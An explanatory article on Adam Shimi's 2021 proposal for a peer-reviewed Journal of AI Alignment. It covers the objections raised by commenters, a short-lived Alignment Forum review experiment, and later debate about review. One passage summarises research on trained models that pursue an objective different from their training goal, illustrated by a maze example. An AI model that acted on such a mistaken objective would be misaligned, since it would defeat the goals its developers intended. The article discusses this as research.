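# Adam Shimi's 2021 proposal for a Journal of AI Alignment

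## What did Shimi propose, and what problem was it meant to solve?

On 9 January 2021, the alignment researcher Adam Shimi proposed an academic journal for AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems, especially very capable ones, act on the goals people intend for them. He set out the idea in a short essay, *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment*, posted on the Alignment Forum, a public website for technical alignment research, and on LessWrong, the larger discussion site linked to it. His working name for the journal was JAA, for Journal of AI Alignment. Nobody founded a journal under that name, but a different group announced a separate one in *An Alignment Journal* (2026).

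The main purpose of JAA was peer review, in which other specialists assess a piece of research, usually before a journal or conference accepts it. Shimi had recent experience of peer review in another field. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) grant report, he had finished a PhD in distributed computing theory in 2020 at IRIT, a computer science institute in Toulouse, and had been working on alignment since the middle of that year with Evan Hubinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley.

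### Where alignment research appeared in early 2021

In computer science, conferences do much of the reviewing that journals do elsewhere. NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences in machine learning, received 9,467 papers in 2020 and accepted 1,898 of them, or 20%, according to its fact sheet for that year. Its instructions called for each reviewer to receive around four to six submissions. Review was double blind, so authors and reviewers did not learn each other's names, and reviewers read and discussed the authors' responses before a decision. Synced (2020) reported complaints about review quality that year, though Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University, who had received a couple of one-sentence reviews himself, thought that "overall things were OK". After a 2021 experiment on how often a second review would reverse a decision, the NeurIPS organisers told rejected authors there was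 "a real possibility that the result says more about the review process" than about the paper.

Shimi expected a paper at NeurIPS to get useful reviews, but he doubted that the reviewers would look at its alignment side as an alignment researcher would. He offered this as a guess and asked readers to correct him.

Researchers could also post a preprint, usually on the arXiv server. A preprint is a paper made public before or without peer review. Readers can see it immediately, but nobody has to comment on it.

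Shimi proposed his journal to readers of the Alignment Forum, whose administrators believed that the internet had largely replaced journals. They wrote in *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021) that journals and conferences might once have been the best tools, but that immediate publication and readers' ratings, which they called a kind of peer review, now looked more promising. The Forum had launched officially on 29 October 2018, according to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry. According to *Welcome & FAQ!*, some 50 to 100 members could post without any review, while everyone else posted on LessWrong and hoped that a member or an administrator would promote the piece. Outsiders could submit directly, with a decision within three days, only from August 2021.

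Much of the detailed criticism happened instead in private Google Docs, where authors shared drafts with people they knew. The LessWrong user who asked *Why is so much discussion happening in private Google Docs?* reported that such drafts often drew ten times as many comments as a typical Forum post, some from people who almost never wrote in public. Later readers saw no sign of many of those comments in the final text.

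Shimi named two works that were "hard sells" to traditional venues. One was *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which examines what happens when a trained model is itself an optimizer. Such a model searches internally for options that score well on its own objective, which may differ from the one used in training. In the paper's toy example, an agent learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. It behaves the same in training whether it has learned to reach doors or to reach red things, and the difference shows only in a maze with blue doors and other red objects. The paper is a conceptual analysis, with definitions, arguments and a glossary, which makes it an awkward fit for conferences that mostly reward new methods with measured results. The authors thank thirteen expert readers by name for feedback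 on earlier versions, but nobody outside that group can tell what the readers objected to or whether the authors agreed.

His other example was *Logical Induction* (2016), a MIRI paper about how to hold reasonable degrees of belief in mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. It presents an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and refines these probabilities over time. Each statement is treated as a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents expresses a belief of 50%. Very roughly, the prices count as good beliefs if no polynomial-time trading strategy that risks only a finite amount can make unlimited profit from them.

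In MIRI's *2018 update our new research directions* (2018), Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that he knew of no venue in AI where one could announce that "we used to be confused about X, and now we can say Y". Such work does seem to have been hard to publish, but it was not impossible. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues published a fifteen-page version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), at TARK, a specialist conference on rationality and knowledge.

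### The two problems

Shimi had two complaints about this situation. The first was that good peer review was hard to get. Conference reviewers would probably not focus on alignment, and work that stayed on arXiv or the Forum seldom received deep feedback. The second was that peer-reviewed research was scattered. With no central source of reviewed alignment papers, people found new work by following particular researchers and the Forum, which he thought made them less open to new ideas. When asked about this about a year later, he said that the Forum favoured a certain style of research, and that anyone who read only the Forum would miss work from, for instance, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an academic group in Berkeley.

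A journal would address both complaints together, but they could also be addressed separately. A reviewing service could supply criticism, and a good reading list could collect papers in one place. An earlier proposal on LessWrong, *Idea: Open Access AI Safety Journal*, listed as one reason against a journal that a regular, reviewed list of preprints and published articles might provide most of the value. Shimi's case for a full journal is therefore strongest for someone who thinks that both needs are serious and that the same institution should meet them.

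### How a paper would pass through JAA

Authors could submit at any time of year. With each paper, JAA would require an explanation of why the work is useful for aligning AI systems and a separate document about its information hazards, meaning risks of harm from spreading true information. For example, an alignment result might help someone build a more capable system without making it safer. NeurIPS had just introduced a similar requirement. Its 2020 call for papers, quoted in *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*, required authors to discuss the positive and negative effects of their work on society and allowed rejection on ethical grounds. Shimi's two requirements were narrower and suited to a field that exists to reduce one kind of risk. He did not settle whether readers would see the hazard document. Publishing it beside the paper would almost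 certainly draw attention to the uses it warned about.

An editor would then take charge of the submission. Shimi wanted one editor from each big lab and perhaps some independent researchers. This followed the model of the Forum, where a board of representatives from the main alignment organisations and a few independents oversees major decisions. The editor would choose the reviewers, and at least one should come from another part of alignment research, to judge the paper with more distance. For example, a decision theorist might review a paper on learned optimization. The editor would moderate the discussion between reviewers and authors until the editors accepted or rejected the paper.

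Accepted papers would be open access, meaning free for anyone to read. The reviews would be published with them under the reviewers' names, a form of open review. Shimi left many details for later discussion, including the number of reviewers, the standard for acceptance, and what editors should do with papers from their own labs. The last question matters more than usual when a few labs employ much of the field and supply the editors.

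Shimi preferred a journal to a conference because a journal takes submissions all year and nobody has to organise a meeting in person. In the comments he added that computer scientists often publish a preprint, then a conference paper and then a journal article, so the journal could accept extended versions of papers that NeurIPS had already taken. He also expected it to give newcomers a good overview of the field. Authors would write for alignment researchers instead of fitting their work into the wider field of machine learning, and if the papers were varied enough, they would keep newcomers from settling on the first approach they met.

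### The objections he anticipated

Shimi expected readers to worry about "publish or perish", the pressure on academics to publish constantly to keep their jobs and grants. He answered that employers and funders create this pressure, and that none of the big alignment institutions was explicitly pushing for publication. MIRI had gone the other way with a policy, which Soares announced in November 2018, of keeping most of its results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, as Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) reported. Shimi's answer holds, by his own account, only as long as getting into JAA has no bearing on jobs or funding, which a journal's editors cannot guarantee.

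A grant made to Shimi less than three months after the post is a small test of the premise. The Long-Term Future Fund, which was then supporting much independent work on AI safety, gave him $60,000 for a year of research. Adam Gleave, who wrote the assessment, relied mainly on Shimi's recent writing on alignment and particularly liked a literature review he had posted on the Forum. That favours Shimi's reply, since a funder read the work and did not ask for a list of publications. But Gleave's main concern was that Shimi's papers in distributed computing had only six citations, and he counted it in Shimi's favour that they had appeared in reasonable conferences, one of them a top venue. He explained that he did not know that area well enough to judge the papers himself. In a larger field, grant-makers would be in that position more often, and a busy one would naturally consult a journal whose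 acceptance really did indicate quality.

Shimi agreed that administration should take as little of researchers' time as possible but denied that reviewing is administration. He argued that reviewing is part of belonging to a research community and takes far less time than mentoring a newcomer. Reviewers also discover ideas and collaborators, and can count on outside criticism of their own papers in return. All this assumes that nobody gets too many papers and that the editors run the process efficiently. If JAA handled forty papers a year with three reviewers each (figures invented for illustration), it would need 120 reviews, or between 1.2 and 2.4 for each of the Forum's 50 to 100 members, which is fewer than a NeurIPS reviewer did for a single conference.

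The likely problem, which the average doesn't show, is that only a handful of people may know enough to review a given paper. Goodwill had also proved insufficient at a larger scale. Synced reported that in 2020 NeurIPS for the first time required authors to agree to review if asked, to enlarge the pool of reviewers and spread the work more fairly. Shimi proposed no such rule. One commenter warned that reviewers procrastinate for weeks or months, and suggested booking them for a two-hour call in which they would read the paper, discuss it and finish the review. Shimi, who had been thinking of a two-week deadline, liked the idea.

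Shimi defended signed reviews on the grounds that anonymity is basically impossible in a small field, though he did not dispute its benefits. In the lab where he did his PhD, colleagues regularly recognised who had written supposedly anonymous papers and were sure they knew which rival was blocking a friend's submission. By the end of his PhD, he could identify most of the reviewers who understood his own work. His argument has a gap, because a reviewer can still deny writing an unsigned review when people guess who wrote it. Shimi did see the main danger of signed reviews, that reviewers would be too polite to reject a bad paper by a friend or a well-known researcher. He trusted the community to manage, because people criticised each other on the Forum every day under their own names.

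The discussion of private Google Docs gives some reason for doubt. Participants there said they held back in public because they represented an organisation or feared being wrong on the permanent record. One estimated that polishing a comment for a public forum took three to five times as long. Comments in a shared document usually carry a name too, so these people were mainly avoiding the wider audience, and JAA would have published every accepted paper's reviews to that audience. The evidence is anecdotal and mixed, since the user who opened the discussion found private documents more stressful than public comments, fearing that a poor remark would mean fewer future invitations. Forum criticism is also a weak precedent for refereeing, because a reviewer has to recommend a verdict, while a Forum reader who finds a friend's post poor can say nothing.

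The remaining objection was that open access would spread information hazards. Shimi replied that a researcher who is worried about a result should not put it anywhere on the internet, because paywalls do not protect papers. He pointed to Sci-Hub, a website that distributes paywalled articles for free. This is a convincing answer about paywalls, but Shimi also remarked that a listing in an official-sounding journal would attract people who want to misuse a paper. That counts somewhat against JAA itself, which would give a risky result more attention than a preprint gets.

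The reply also depends on authors recognising a hazard in advance. MIRI had adopted its secrecy partly because Soares thought they often could not. He thought it was very difficult to predict which other ideas an insight might lead to, and concluded that some results should be delayed, possibly for a very long time. If he was right, authors filling in a form at submission would identify the obvious hazards but miss some of the ones that worried MIRI most.

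### The work he left to others

Shimi listed three tasks. The community would have to decide how the journal should function, and he invited readers to begin in the comments. Someone would have to build a website, a template and a tool for submissions and reviews. He thought one person or a small team could do this in six months to a year, though he called that "a bit of a wild guess". Someone would also have to run the journal, find new reviewers and deal with everyone involved, a part-time or full-time job that the Long-Term Future Fund might pay for. The earlier *Idea* was more optimistic, estimating that one to three volunteers could probably start an open-access journal. Shimi's time estimate for the software may have been too high, since he planned on new code when NeurIPS was already using an existing platform, OpenReview, to assign its submissions.

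Shimi wanted to help design the journal and said he would definitely review for it, but building and running it were "not things I want to do with my time". He hoped that one of the many people with technical or organisational skills and an interest in AI risk would take the project on.

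## Would a new journal have helped the field or harmed it?

Alignment researchers had argued about a journal before Shimi's post. The day after it appeared, commenters linked twice to *Idea*, an earlier LessWrong proposal for an open-access journal of AI safety. Both discussions used that broader label more or less interchangeably with alignment. Its author hoped a dedicated journal would make the field more visible, accept rigorous work too far from the mainstream for other venues, and give researchers a respectable place to publish with less effort.

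One commenter said that nearly all of the proposed benefits depended on the journal becoming respectable. Otherwise it would barely raise the field's visibility, nobody would care about publishing in it, and it would do little for academic careers. It could also do harm, because AI researchers who came to see safety as "that fringe field" with its own obscure journal would be more reluctant to work on it. The commenter wanted to see a plan for earning respect first, and guessed that this would take a senior AI researcher's effort. Someone else thought a well-established institution, such as MIRI or Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, would have to start the journal, with funding and an experienced full-time editor.

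The proposer accepted most of this but thought that even a 10% chance of success might justify trying, given the possible benefit. The critic disagreed because this kind of project takes up other people's time. After one failure, they are less enthusiastic about the next attempt, and if several weak journals survive, authors and readers are split between them. An attempt at 20% effort could therefore ruin the chances of one at 90% effort that would have worked. If the serious attempt came first and failed, people could at least be fairly confident that the project was not feasible.

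To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a quick attempt has the proposer's 10% chance of success and that a serious attempt a few years later would have a 30% chance. Making the quick attempt first gives the field two tries, but if its failure lowers the later chance to less than about 22%, waiting is more likely to produce a good journal. This leaves out the value of having a journal sooner and the harm to the field's reputation in the meantime. A journal started by one to three volunteers, as the proposer imagined, sounds a lot like the quick attempt. Shimi's plan was more demanding, but it had nobody to run it.

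### Prestige

The fullest criticism of Shimi's post, *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment*, came from a commenter the others call Ryan. He opposed founding a journal straight away but thought the idea could become worthwhile within a few years. In his view, a journal's main purpose was to certify that papers are good and, to a lesser extent, that the field is good. Certification helps the field grow and its researchers build careers, but only if the journal is prestigious enough. He thought safety papers gained this kind of credit from the large AI conferences NeurIPS and AAAI and from the established journals JMLR and JAIR, but not from *Futures*, a journal of futures studies, or the AGI journal, which is devoted to artificial general intelligence. He expected that a new journal would by default be no more prestigious than those two.

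Ryan also warned of a backlash. Critics on Twitter had attacked the *Journal of Causal Inference*, which he associated with Judea Pearl, a leading researcher on how to infer causes from data. He considered Pearl's field somewhat more advanced than AI safety, so he expected a safety journal to face at least as much criticism.

Another commenter, Rohin, saw few benefits in a journal "(yet)" and gave the AGI journal, which had published some safety work, as a precedent. He had heard safety researchers dismiss a paper as probably not worth reading because it appeared there, and had heard others recommend the journal as a last resort for work that no "real conference" would take. These remarks are second-hand, and Rohin chose not to name the speakers, but they are still awkward for Shimi because safety researchers are the people most likely to read a specialist journal sympathetically. Shimi had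 not known about the AGI journal and called it a good point.

How much this counts against JAA depends on its purpose. Shimi mostly wanted expert criticism and a central collection of reviewed papers, and a journal can provide both without impressing anyone outside the field. That answers part of Ryan's argument, since a journal that certifies nothing might still be useful. But authors need some reason to choose it over a preprint, and Rohin had heard people use a journal's name to decide what to skip. A central collection is not much use if its intended readers assume that its papers couldn't get published elsewhere.

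Another commenter agreed with Ryan about the timing but thought the problem with prestige went deeper. Much of the work on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum came from researchers motivated by existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) or by effective altruism, a movement to do the most good with limited resources. They often chose a topic because it mattered for existential risk and lacked the credibility to attract enough academic work. If the topic later became credible, they and their funders would typically move to something else. The commenter called it a paradox to seek academic prestige for work that had avoided it, and thought the energy was better spent elsewhere.

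This describes well how some people choose topics, but it doesn't quite show that a journal would be pointless. If a journal made a neglected topic respectable and academics took it up, the original researchers might well leave, but more people would be working on the topic than before. That looks like success if the goal is to reduce the risk. The argument is stronger as a warning about staffing, because the journal would keep losing the people who had the most reason to edit it and write for it.

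### Whether to wait

Ryan's case for waiting also rested on the claim that existing venues were quickly becoming friendlier. Several conferences had introduced submission keywords like "AI safety and trustworthiness", and authors could now expect reviewers who were on average neutral or even vaguely sympathetic. About ten safety papers had appeared in such venues over the previous year, and their authors would review under the same keyword the next time. More sympathetic reviewers would accept more safety papers, whose authors would then become reviewers too.

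Ten papers is a small start, given that NeurIPS alone accepted 1,898 in 2020. The process would also tend to help the kind of paper that already does fairly well at conferences, because the new reviewers are the people who wrote those papers. It would do less for work like *Logical Induction*. Ryan conceded that this paper and "AI safety via debate", a proposal to have AI systems argue against each other before a human judge, were examples of work that was still very hard to publish. He also admitted that researchers felt pressure to make their work more "normie". He wrote that all of this "sucks", but he thought it was acceptable in exchange for belonging to a high-prestige field. He and Shimi therefore agreed that conferences served some alignment research badly, but disagreed about how much the field should give up to avoid that.

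He expected the balance to change in 1.5 to 3 years, which from January 2021 means between the middle of 2022 and the start of 2024. By then safety research might have outgrown what the conferences would absorb, so that they were rejecting a lot of great papers. There might be enough professors at top universities to give a journal decent status, and someone might be about to start a worse one. When Shimi asked him to be more specific, Ryan replied that he had no guaranteed trigger and perhaps shouldn't have one, but that he would want the following to be mostly true:

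- AI safety researchers publish 3 to 10 times as many papers a year as causal inference researchers did in 2021.
- About three "highly aligned" tenured professors at top-10 schools, and about three "mostly-aligned" tenured professors with around 10,000 citations, want to edit the journal.
- More than 20 great papers a year cannot get into other top AI journals. He put the number in early 2021 at about 2.
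- There is more than a 20% chance that some other group will create a similar but worse journal within the following three years.

Ryan didn't say how many causal inference papers there were, so the first condition is hard to check, but the comparison makes sense if even that larger field had trouble with its own journal. The second condition implies a different editorial board from Shimi's, which would have drawn mainly on the big alignment labs. Ryan wanted people whose reputations mainstream academics already accepted, and "aligned" here presumably means that they share the field's concerns about AI. This condition is hard to meet, since these professors would have to exist and want the job.

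The third condition bears most directly on Shimi's argument. If only about two great papers a year had no other venue, a journal in 2021 would have had to fill its issues with weaker work or with papers that other venues also wanted. Ryan's figure is a guess, however, and it probably leaves out papers that were never written, because researchers who expect a conference to reject them may post the idea on the Forum instead. Even so, a tenfold increase within three years was a lot to expect.

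The fourth condition differs from the others because a rival would make it more urgent to start a journal without making the journal any better. Another commenter raised a similar worry, asking whether Elsevier, a large commercial publisher, might create a closed-access alignment journal if nobody founded an open one first. Shimi was not concerned, because many people in alignment came from computer science, where researchers had long pushed for open access, and he did not think Elsevier would find the editors or the papers. His reasoning is plausible for a commercial publisher. It is less reassuring about a well-meaning but careless group inside the field, which could offer open access and might recruit its friends.

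### Isolation and careers

David, another commenter, objected mainly that a journal would offer no real benefits. He argued that outlets with robust peer review already existed, and that preprints and conferences let researchers build on each other's work quickly, whereas papers in traditional journals were often a year or more out of date when they appeared. He also identified a drawback that Shimi had not mentioned. A separate journal could insulate safety researchers further from mainstream AI, and it would probably make academic careers harder for them, because narrow journals do little for most measures of academic prestige.

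Shimi answered that a journal's slowness hardly matters in small subfields that use arXiv, where a paper is already old news by the time of the conference. He also thought a journal could move faster, for instance by not giving reviewers two months when they all do the work in the last week. This is a fair reply to the claim that journals hold up research, though it means most specialists would first see results somewhere other than the journal. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a later article in Transformer, a publication that covers AI, reported that the field moves too quickly for traditional peer-reviewed publications to keep up. That supports David's complaint about journals, but it also makes the slower parts of the conference system look less adequate than he suggested.

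Shimi's most effective reply was about careers. He agreed that isolation was a risk, but pointed out that computer scientists build their careers on conference papers. In the recruiting processes he knew of, conference papers counted, and perhaps also having at least one journal paper. Because JAA would be open to extended conference papers, an author could get both the conference credit and the specialist review. Daniel, who had at first agreed with David's worries about isolation and careers, wrote that this reply "mostly addressed" his own.

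It does so for authors whose work can get into a conference. They would still present it to mainstream researchers, and would lose only the time it takes to write a longer version for the journal afterwards. Researchers whose work is a "hard sell" have no conference paper to extend, and a paper in JAA would count for little with the employers Shimi described. He hoped the journal might eventually do well enough on prestige metrics if it collected enough great papers, but Ryan had asked where these papers would come from. The reply also depends on the journal accepting extended versions of conference papers. The Alignment Journal of 2026 is archival, and according to *An Alignment Journal*, authors may not publish the same work in another journal or conference, though they may post preprints.

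### Smaller alternatives and offers of help

David added that if someone started a journal, it should be an overlay journal on arXiv. An overlay journal reviews and endorses papers that stay on a preprint server. Commenters on *Idea* had suggested the same thing. One thought the project would quite likely go wrong, and liked that the articles would still be on arXiv if it did. Another expected authors to gain useful reviews and some promotion, but had no idea whether they would use it. Shimi had not thought of the format and called it "a great idea" that might remove the need for a full-time administrator.

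An overlay journal meets several of the practical objections because readers get the paper at once, it costs less to run, and its failure would do less damage. Such a journal wouldn't solve the problem of prestige, since a badly regarded overlay journal could make safety look like a fringe field as easily as a printed one could. A commenter who disliked the incentives of traditional journals pointed to a similar system at eLife, which reviewed only papers already public as preprints, published the reviews and then selected the best papers. The commenter thought posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum should count as preprints too.

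Daniel preferred a textbook, an encyclopedia or a compilation of existing papers, which would not prevent anyone from publishing in normal academic journals. This could have replaced JAA's overview for newcomers, which David also doubted a journal would do well, but not its reviews of new papers. Shimi thought alignment was too unsettled for a textbook because different research directions did not even share the same fundamentals. Another commenter, Kaj, replied that textbooks in many fields set out competing theories without choosing between them, and recalled psychology courses that had presented three incompatible theories of one phenomenon. Daniel thought that trying to write the book would itself give researchers more perspective on the field, but they did not settle the matter.

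Shimi also had supporters. One commenter called the journal a good idea and suggested how to make reviewers finish on time. Two more offered to help, though neither offered to run the journal. One offered to help "in any way", and the other linked to three co-authored academic articles on alignment. Shimi reminded this second volunteer that he did not plan to make the journal himself, and promised to try to pass on any news. He had meanwhile suggested something smaller to the critics, a system for requesting reviews on the Alignment Forum, and Rohin was interested enough to try it as an experiment.

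## Does formal review give better feedback than a forum?

Reviewers can decide whether a paper is good enough to publish (quality control) and explain in detail where an argument fails or a term is unclear. Occasionally they also suggest an idea that takes the work further. Shimi and his commenters often discussed all of this together as "feedback" or "peer review", although a process that does one of these jobs well may do the others badly.

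One commenter, who had published a few physics papers, was surprised that Shimi expected deep feedback from peer review. The only useful comment a reviewer had ever given them pointed out a typo in an equation. The rest was gatekeeping, and other physicists seemed to have had the same experience. The commenter later partly agreed with Shimi, because other people had said that review sometimes works well in practice, and because a personal request to review a specific piece of work might motivate someone to put in more effort than usual. A forum could also send such requests, so this is not really an argument for a journal.

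Another commenter told Shimi to distinguish between wanting more feedback from peers and wanting more peer review. In this commenter's experience, academic review is mainly quality control, so the feedback is narrow. The remarks that help a field most, such as "maybe if you combine your X with this Y", appear more often in private documents and comment sections than in formal reviews. The commenter did not think those places worked especially well either, because someone who goes months without reading the Forum, as this person did, has little motivation to comment on a two-month-old post.

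### Feedback in private documents

David, who had published in specialist journals such as *Health Security*, found it far-fetched that a journal would give deeper reviews than he already got informally on his AI safety ideas. Shimi mostly agreed about private Google Docs, and expected a journal's reviews to be about as good as the comments there or a little worse. But he disagreed about the Forum, where posts rarely got feedback that deep. The most useful feedback he had seen there recently was a review of a paper by Alex Turner, and it came from a review process on LessWrong.

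Shimi objected that the private documents shut most people out. He saw no other peer review by people who knew the subject for the kind of research he had in mind, and researchers without the right contacts might get no feedback at all. Open review would let everyone read the criticism and would give newcomers a way to ask for it. Authors might also hear from people they would never have sent a draft to.

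Shimi's case is therefore mainly about access. It is convincing for a newcomer, who has little to lose, but much less convincing for a well-connected researcher who already gets good comments within days.

### Tokens for reviews

Shimi's fallback was a review system within the Alignment Forum. Reviewers would sign up, and authors would spend a token to request a review. An administrator would assign a reviewer, who would summarise the work, explain its strengths and problems, and propose new ideas. Once the administrators had approved the review, the reviewer would earn a token to spend on a review of their own work. Established users would receive some tokens at the start, and newcomers could earn one by writing a good summary of existing research. Shimi also considered offering personal mentorship for about three tokens.

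Reviewers were asked for detailed criticism and suggestions but not a verdict, so the system avoided most of the argument about prestige. It also gave people a reason to write reviews, but experienced researchers, whose reviews are probably the most useful, often have the least need for tokens. Each review uses up one token and creates another, so the system keeps going only if reviewers spend what they earn. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Forum hands out 20 tokens and reviewers spend half of those they earn. The first 20 reviews lead to ten more, then five, and so on, until the system stops after about 40 reviews unless newcomers' summaries bring in new tokens.

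Another commenter suggested raising money to pay reviewers, perhaps from the Long-Term Future Fund. Rohin was willing to try the token system because it had a narrower aim. He thought it made sense as a way to give researchers, particularly new ones, public feedback.

### The experiment of February 2021

Shimi then announced a trial that did not use tokens, in *Suggestions of posts on the AF to review* (16 February 2021). He, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret would review some Forum posts in depth and ask authors and readers whether the reviews were useful. They hoped to learn enough to write guidelines for an official review process. Members of the LessWrong team supported the project, but it was unofficial. Shimi admitted that he did not know how to write a good review of a technical post, and that he usually commented on work close to his own.

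The three asked readers which posts to review. Five people answered, and each suggested at least one post of their own. Charlie Steiner had received no feedback on his. Another author had co-written a post arguing that quantum computing was not a promising approach to alignment, but readers asked why the author thought it was useful. These answers fit Shimi's complaint about the Forum, though an offer of reviews attracts people who feel they have had too little feedback.

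John Wentworth distinguished two kinds of post in his answer. Much of the work on the Forum is exploratory. Authors try out concepts before settling the details, and he thought readers should tolerate the gaps. At other times an author has a finished claim and wants people to try hard to refute it, which Wentworth called a "come at me bro" review. He wanted authors to be able to request one when they were ready, and readers to put more trust in posts that survived. He offered several of his own posts for this kind of review and invited objections to their usefulness as well as their proofs.

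Shimi had a similar idea, in which authors could request a review for more polished research and a tag would show that the post had passed peer review. The tag would restore some of the quality control that the token system left out. Letting authors request reviews would also help with another reader's concern. This reader wanted the group to ask authors for permission before reviewing their posts, because many people, including accomplished researchers, already feared that posting would hurt their reputation, and their friends would actually read a review on the Forum. Shimi thought that people who publish openly should value a thoughtful review, but agreed that the group should at least notify them first.

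### The review of "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute"

Shimi wrote the first review, *Review of "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute"*, and Collman and Perret approved it. It covers a post by Daniel Kokotajlo about how soon someone might build transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Kokotajlo had suggested the post for review himself, partly because it had received less feedback than he expected.

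An OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten, so +12 OOMs means a trillion times more computing power. Ajeya Cotra had forecast a 50% chance that this would be enough for transformative AI, given what researchers knew in 2020. Kokotajlo described several systems that someone could build with that much computing power and argued that the chance was higher. He calculated that if it was 80% and the rest of Cotra's forecast stayed the same, the median date for transformative AI would fall in the late 2030s.

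Judging the post on its own terms, the reviewers found the scenarios worrying and broadly agreed with the point Kokotajlo drew from them, but complained that he left too much of the argument in his references. Their more serious criticism concerned its relevance to the field. They thought the post mattered only if a trillionfold increase was possible fairly soon, and that Kokotajlo had not defended that assumption. They thought such an increase would take several breakthroughs in hardware, and pointed out that bandwidth, the rate at which a system can move data, grows far more slowly than computing power.

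Kokotajlo thanked them for the review and replied that he had neither assumed this nor believed it. The trillionfold increase was a thought experiment. If it would very probably be enough, he argued, then a smaller increase that might happen soon was also more likely to be enough. Shimi reread the post and found that he had misread "by" as "at" where Kokotajlo wrote that most of the probability should lie "by" a certain amount of computing power.

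Shimi conceded the misreading but still did not see why scenarios that need 12 orders of magnitude should make anyone more optimistic about six. He argued that showing something can be made for 10^12 dollars is no reason to think 10^6 dollars would be enough.

Kokotajlo answered that when people rule out some possibilities, they should raise the probability of all the others in proportion. As an invented example, suppose a reader gives a 20% chance that six orders of magnitude or fewer will be enough, 30% that it will take seven to 12, and 50% that it will take more. If the post persuades this reader to lower the 50% to 20%, the other two figures rise to 32% and 48%.

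Collman used a game to show how this can go wrong. A player tosses two fair coins and scores 1 if the first is heads, 2 if the first is tails and the second heads, and 3 if both are tails. The chances are 50%, 25% and 25%. The player then sees that the second coin is heads, which rules out a score of 3. Raising the other two chances in proportion gives about 67% and 33%, but the correct answer is 50% each, because the second coin carries no information about the first. Similarly, suppose someone thinks that a small increase will be enough only if methods combine in some unexpected way. Reading about what brute scale can do gives them little reason to change their estimate of how likely a small increase is to be enough.

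Kokotajlo pointed out that the usual rule still works in this game, since seeing the second coin also eliminates half of the ways to score 1. He accepted that the effect of his post depended on a reader's other beliefs, but added that his scenarios were almost as convincing with 10 or 11 OOMs as with 12, which should move still more probability towards small increases. Collman thought the right change for small increases lay somewhere between none and a proportional one, but was not sure where. After several more rounds, Kokotajlo suggested a call.

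The review did poorly as quality control. Although three people worked on it, their main criticism was of an assumption Kokotajlo hadn't made. He would probably have corrected this at once if they had shown him a draft in a Google Doc. The review was much better at starting a discussion, in which Kokotajlo agreed that his post had not explained how to distribute the probability below 12 OOMs. This supports the commenter who thought the best feedback comes in conversation, although in this case it took a formal review to start the conversation.

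Readers had to follow the comments to benefit from it. Someone who later organised prizes for reviews on LessWrong had discussed this review without taking in the whole exchange. They afterwards agreed that its main criticism was unfair to the post. Kokotajlo still thought the reviewers deserved a reward.

Perret wrote the second review, of Abram Demski's research agenda *Learning Normativity*. Demski wanted AI systems to learn norms from human feedback even though no feedback is fully reliable. His main example was how people learn a language without knowing all its rules. Perret objected that language has no single standard of correct use, because norms differ between, for instance, journalism and fiction. He also recommended moving a technical section into a separate post. An author can act on comments like these with or without a journal.

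In *Reviews for the Alignment Forum*, Shimi, Collman and Perret said they wanted a better idea of what peer review for alignment would look like. The series seems to have ended after these two reviews. The project does not appear to have produced any published guidelines or led to an official process.

### The annual review as a substitute

Almost two years later, people on LessWrong were still discussing how to set up such a process. In the winter of 2022–23, an organiser of the site's annual review posted *Review AI Alignment posts to help figure out ...*, which encouraged users to review alignment research as part of it. In the annual review, users assess and vote on posts from an earlier year, in this case 2021, and the results of this round came out on 1 February 2023. The organiser had often heard people wish for more review in alignment, but hesitated to create anything official because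 the field had so few shared standards and maintaining it would take time. The annual review could serve as a test and a "bandaid" in the meantime. Users had nominated 88 alignment posts.

These reviews came at least a year late for authors. One participant thought detailed reviews were probably most useful soon after publication, and that broad assessments were better suited to looking back after two years.

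The post mentioned Rohin among the people who had talked about the need for review, but he replied that his opinion was mixed. He thought a lot of alignment work was confused or lacked arguments for its claims. But to fix this, reviewers would have to reason better than the authors, which he thought unlikely. He expected reviewers to repeat old disagreements about whether the research was worth doing and to neglect the details. Buck, whom the post also mentioned, agreed.

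Someone then proposed splitting each review into sections on the work's importance and its details. Rohin said that academic reviewers already concentrate on details, whereas typical commenters on LessWrong and the Forum did not seem to know enough machine learning to judge the details of a technical paper. In an earlier discussion of an alignment review, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI had raised a similar problem with verdicts, comparing them to having biologists decide which physics papers to publish. That is a serious objection to a ranking, but a reviewer who cannot say whether a research direction is promising may still find a mistake in a proof.

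Another commenter thought Rohin had set too high a standard for reviewers, who need only make different mistakes from the authors, not fewer. Suppose an author catches 80% of the errors in a draft and a weaker reviewer would catch only 50%. If the two tend to miss different things, the reviewer still finds about half of what the author missed, which reduces the remaining errors from 20% to about 10%. If they tend to miss the same things, the reviewer may find almost nothing. Rohin accepted that he had overstated his case but still didn't expect reviewers to catch much. In alignment, people who work on the same approach probably share many assumptions, and outsiders may not be able to follow the details. Shimi's plan to include at least one reviewer from another part of the field would help only if that person could understand the paper.

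Rohin did think detailed reviews were useful, but mainly to readers. A good reviewer can point out where the evidence is stronger or weaker than it looks, which helps readers decide how much to believe. The reviewer abstracts planned in *An Alignment Journal* would do much the same. But Rohin already gave authors comments in private, and he estimated that making them public would take maybe ten times as much work, because he would have to write for people with very different backgrounds and hold himself to a higher standard. Open review therefore means much more work for the busiest reviewers, largely for the benefit of other people.

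Seb Farquhar proposed paying for that work. He had heard that alignment researchers already got enough feedback from their peers, but he doubted it. Criticism from people who think differently is uncomfortable to receive and takes effort to use, so authors probably ask for too little of it, and reviewers offer too little because careful criticism is hard work. He thought existing venues did not solve this because they had few alignment experts, their reviews were often careless, and even a good review took around four months.

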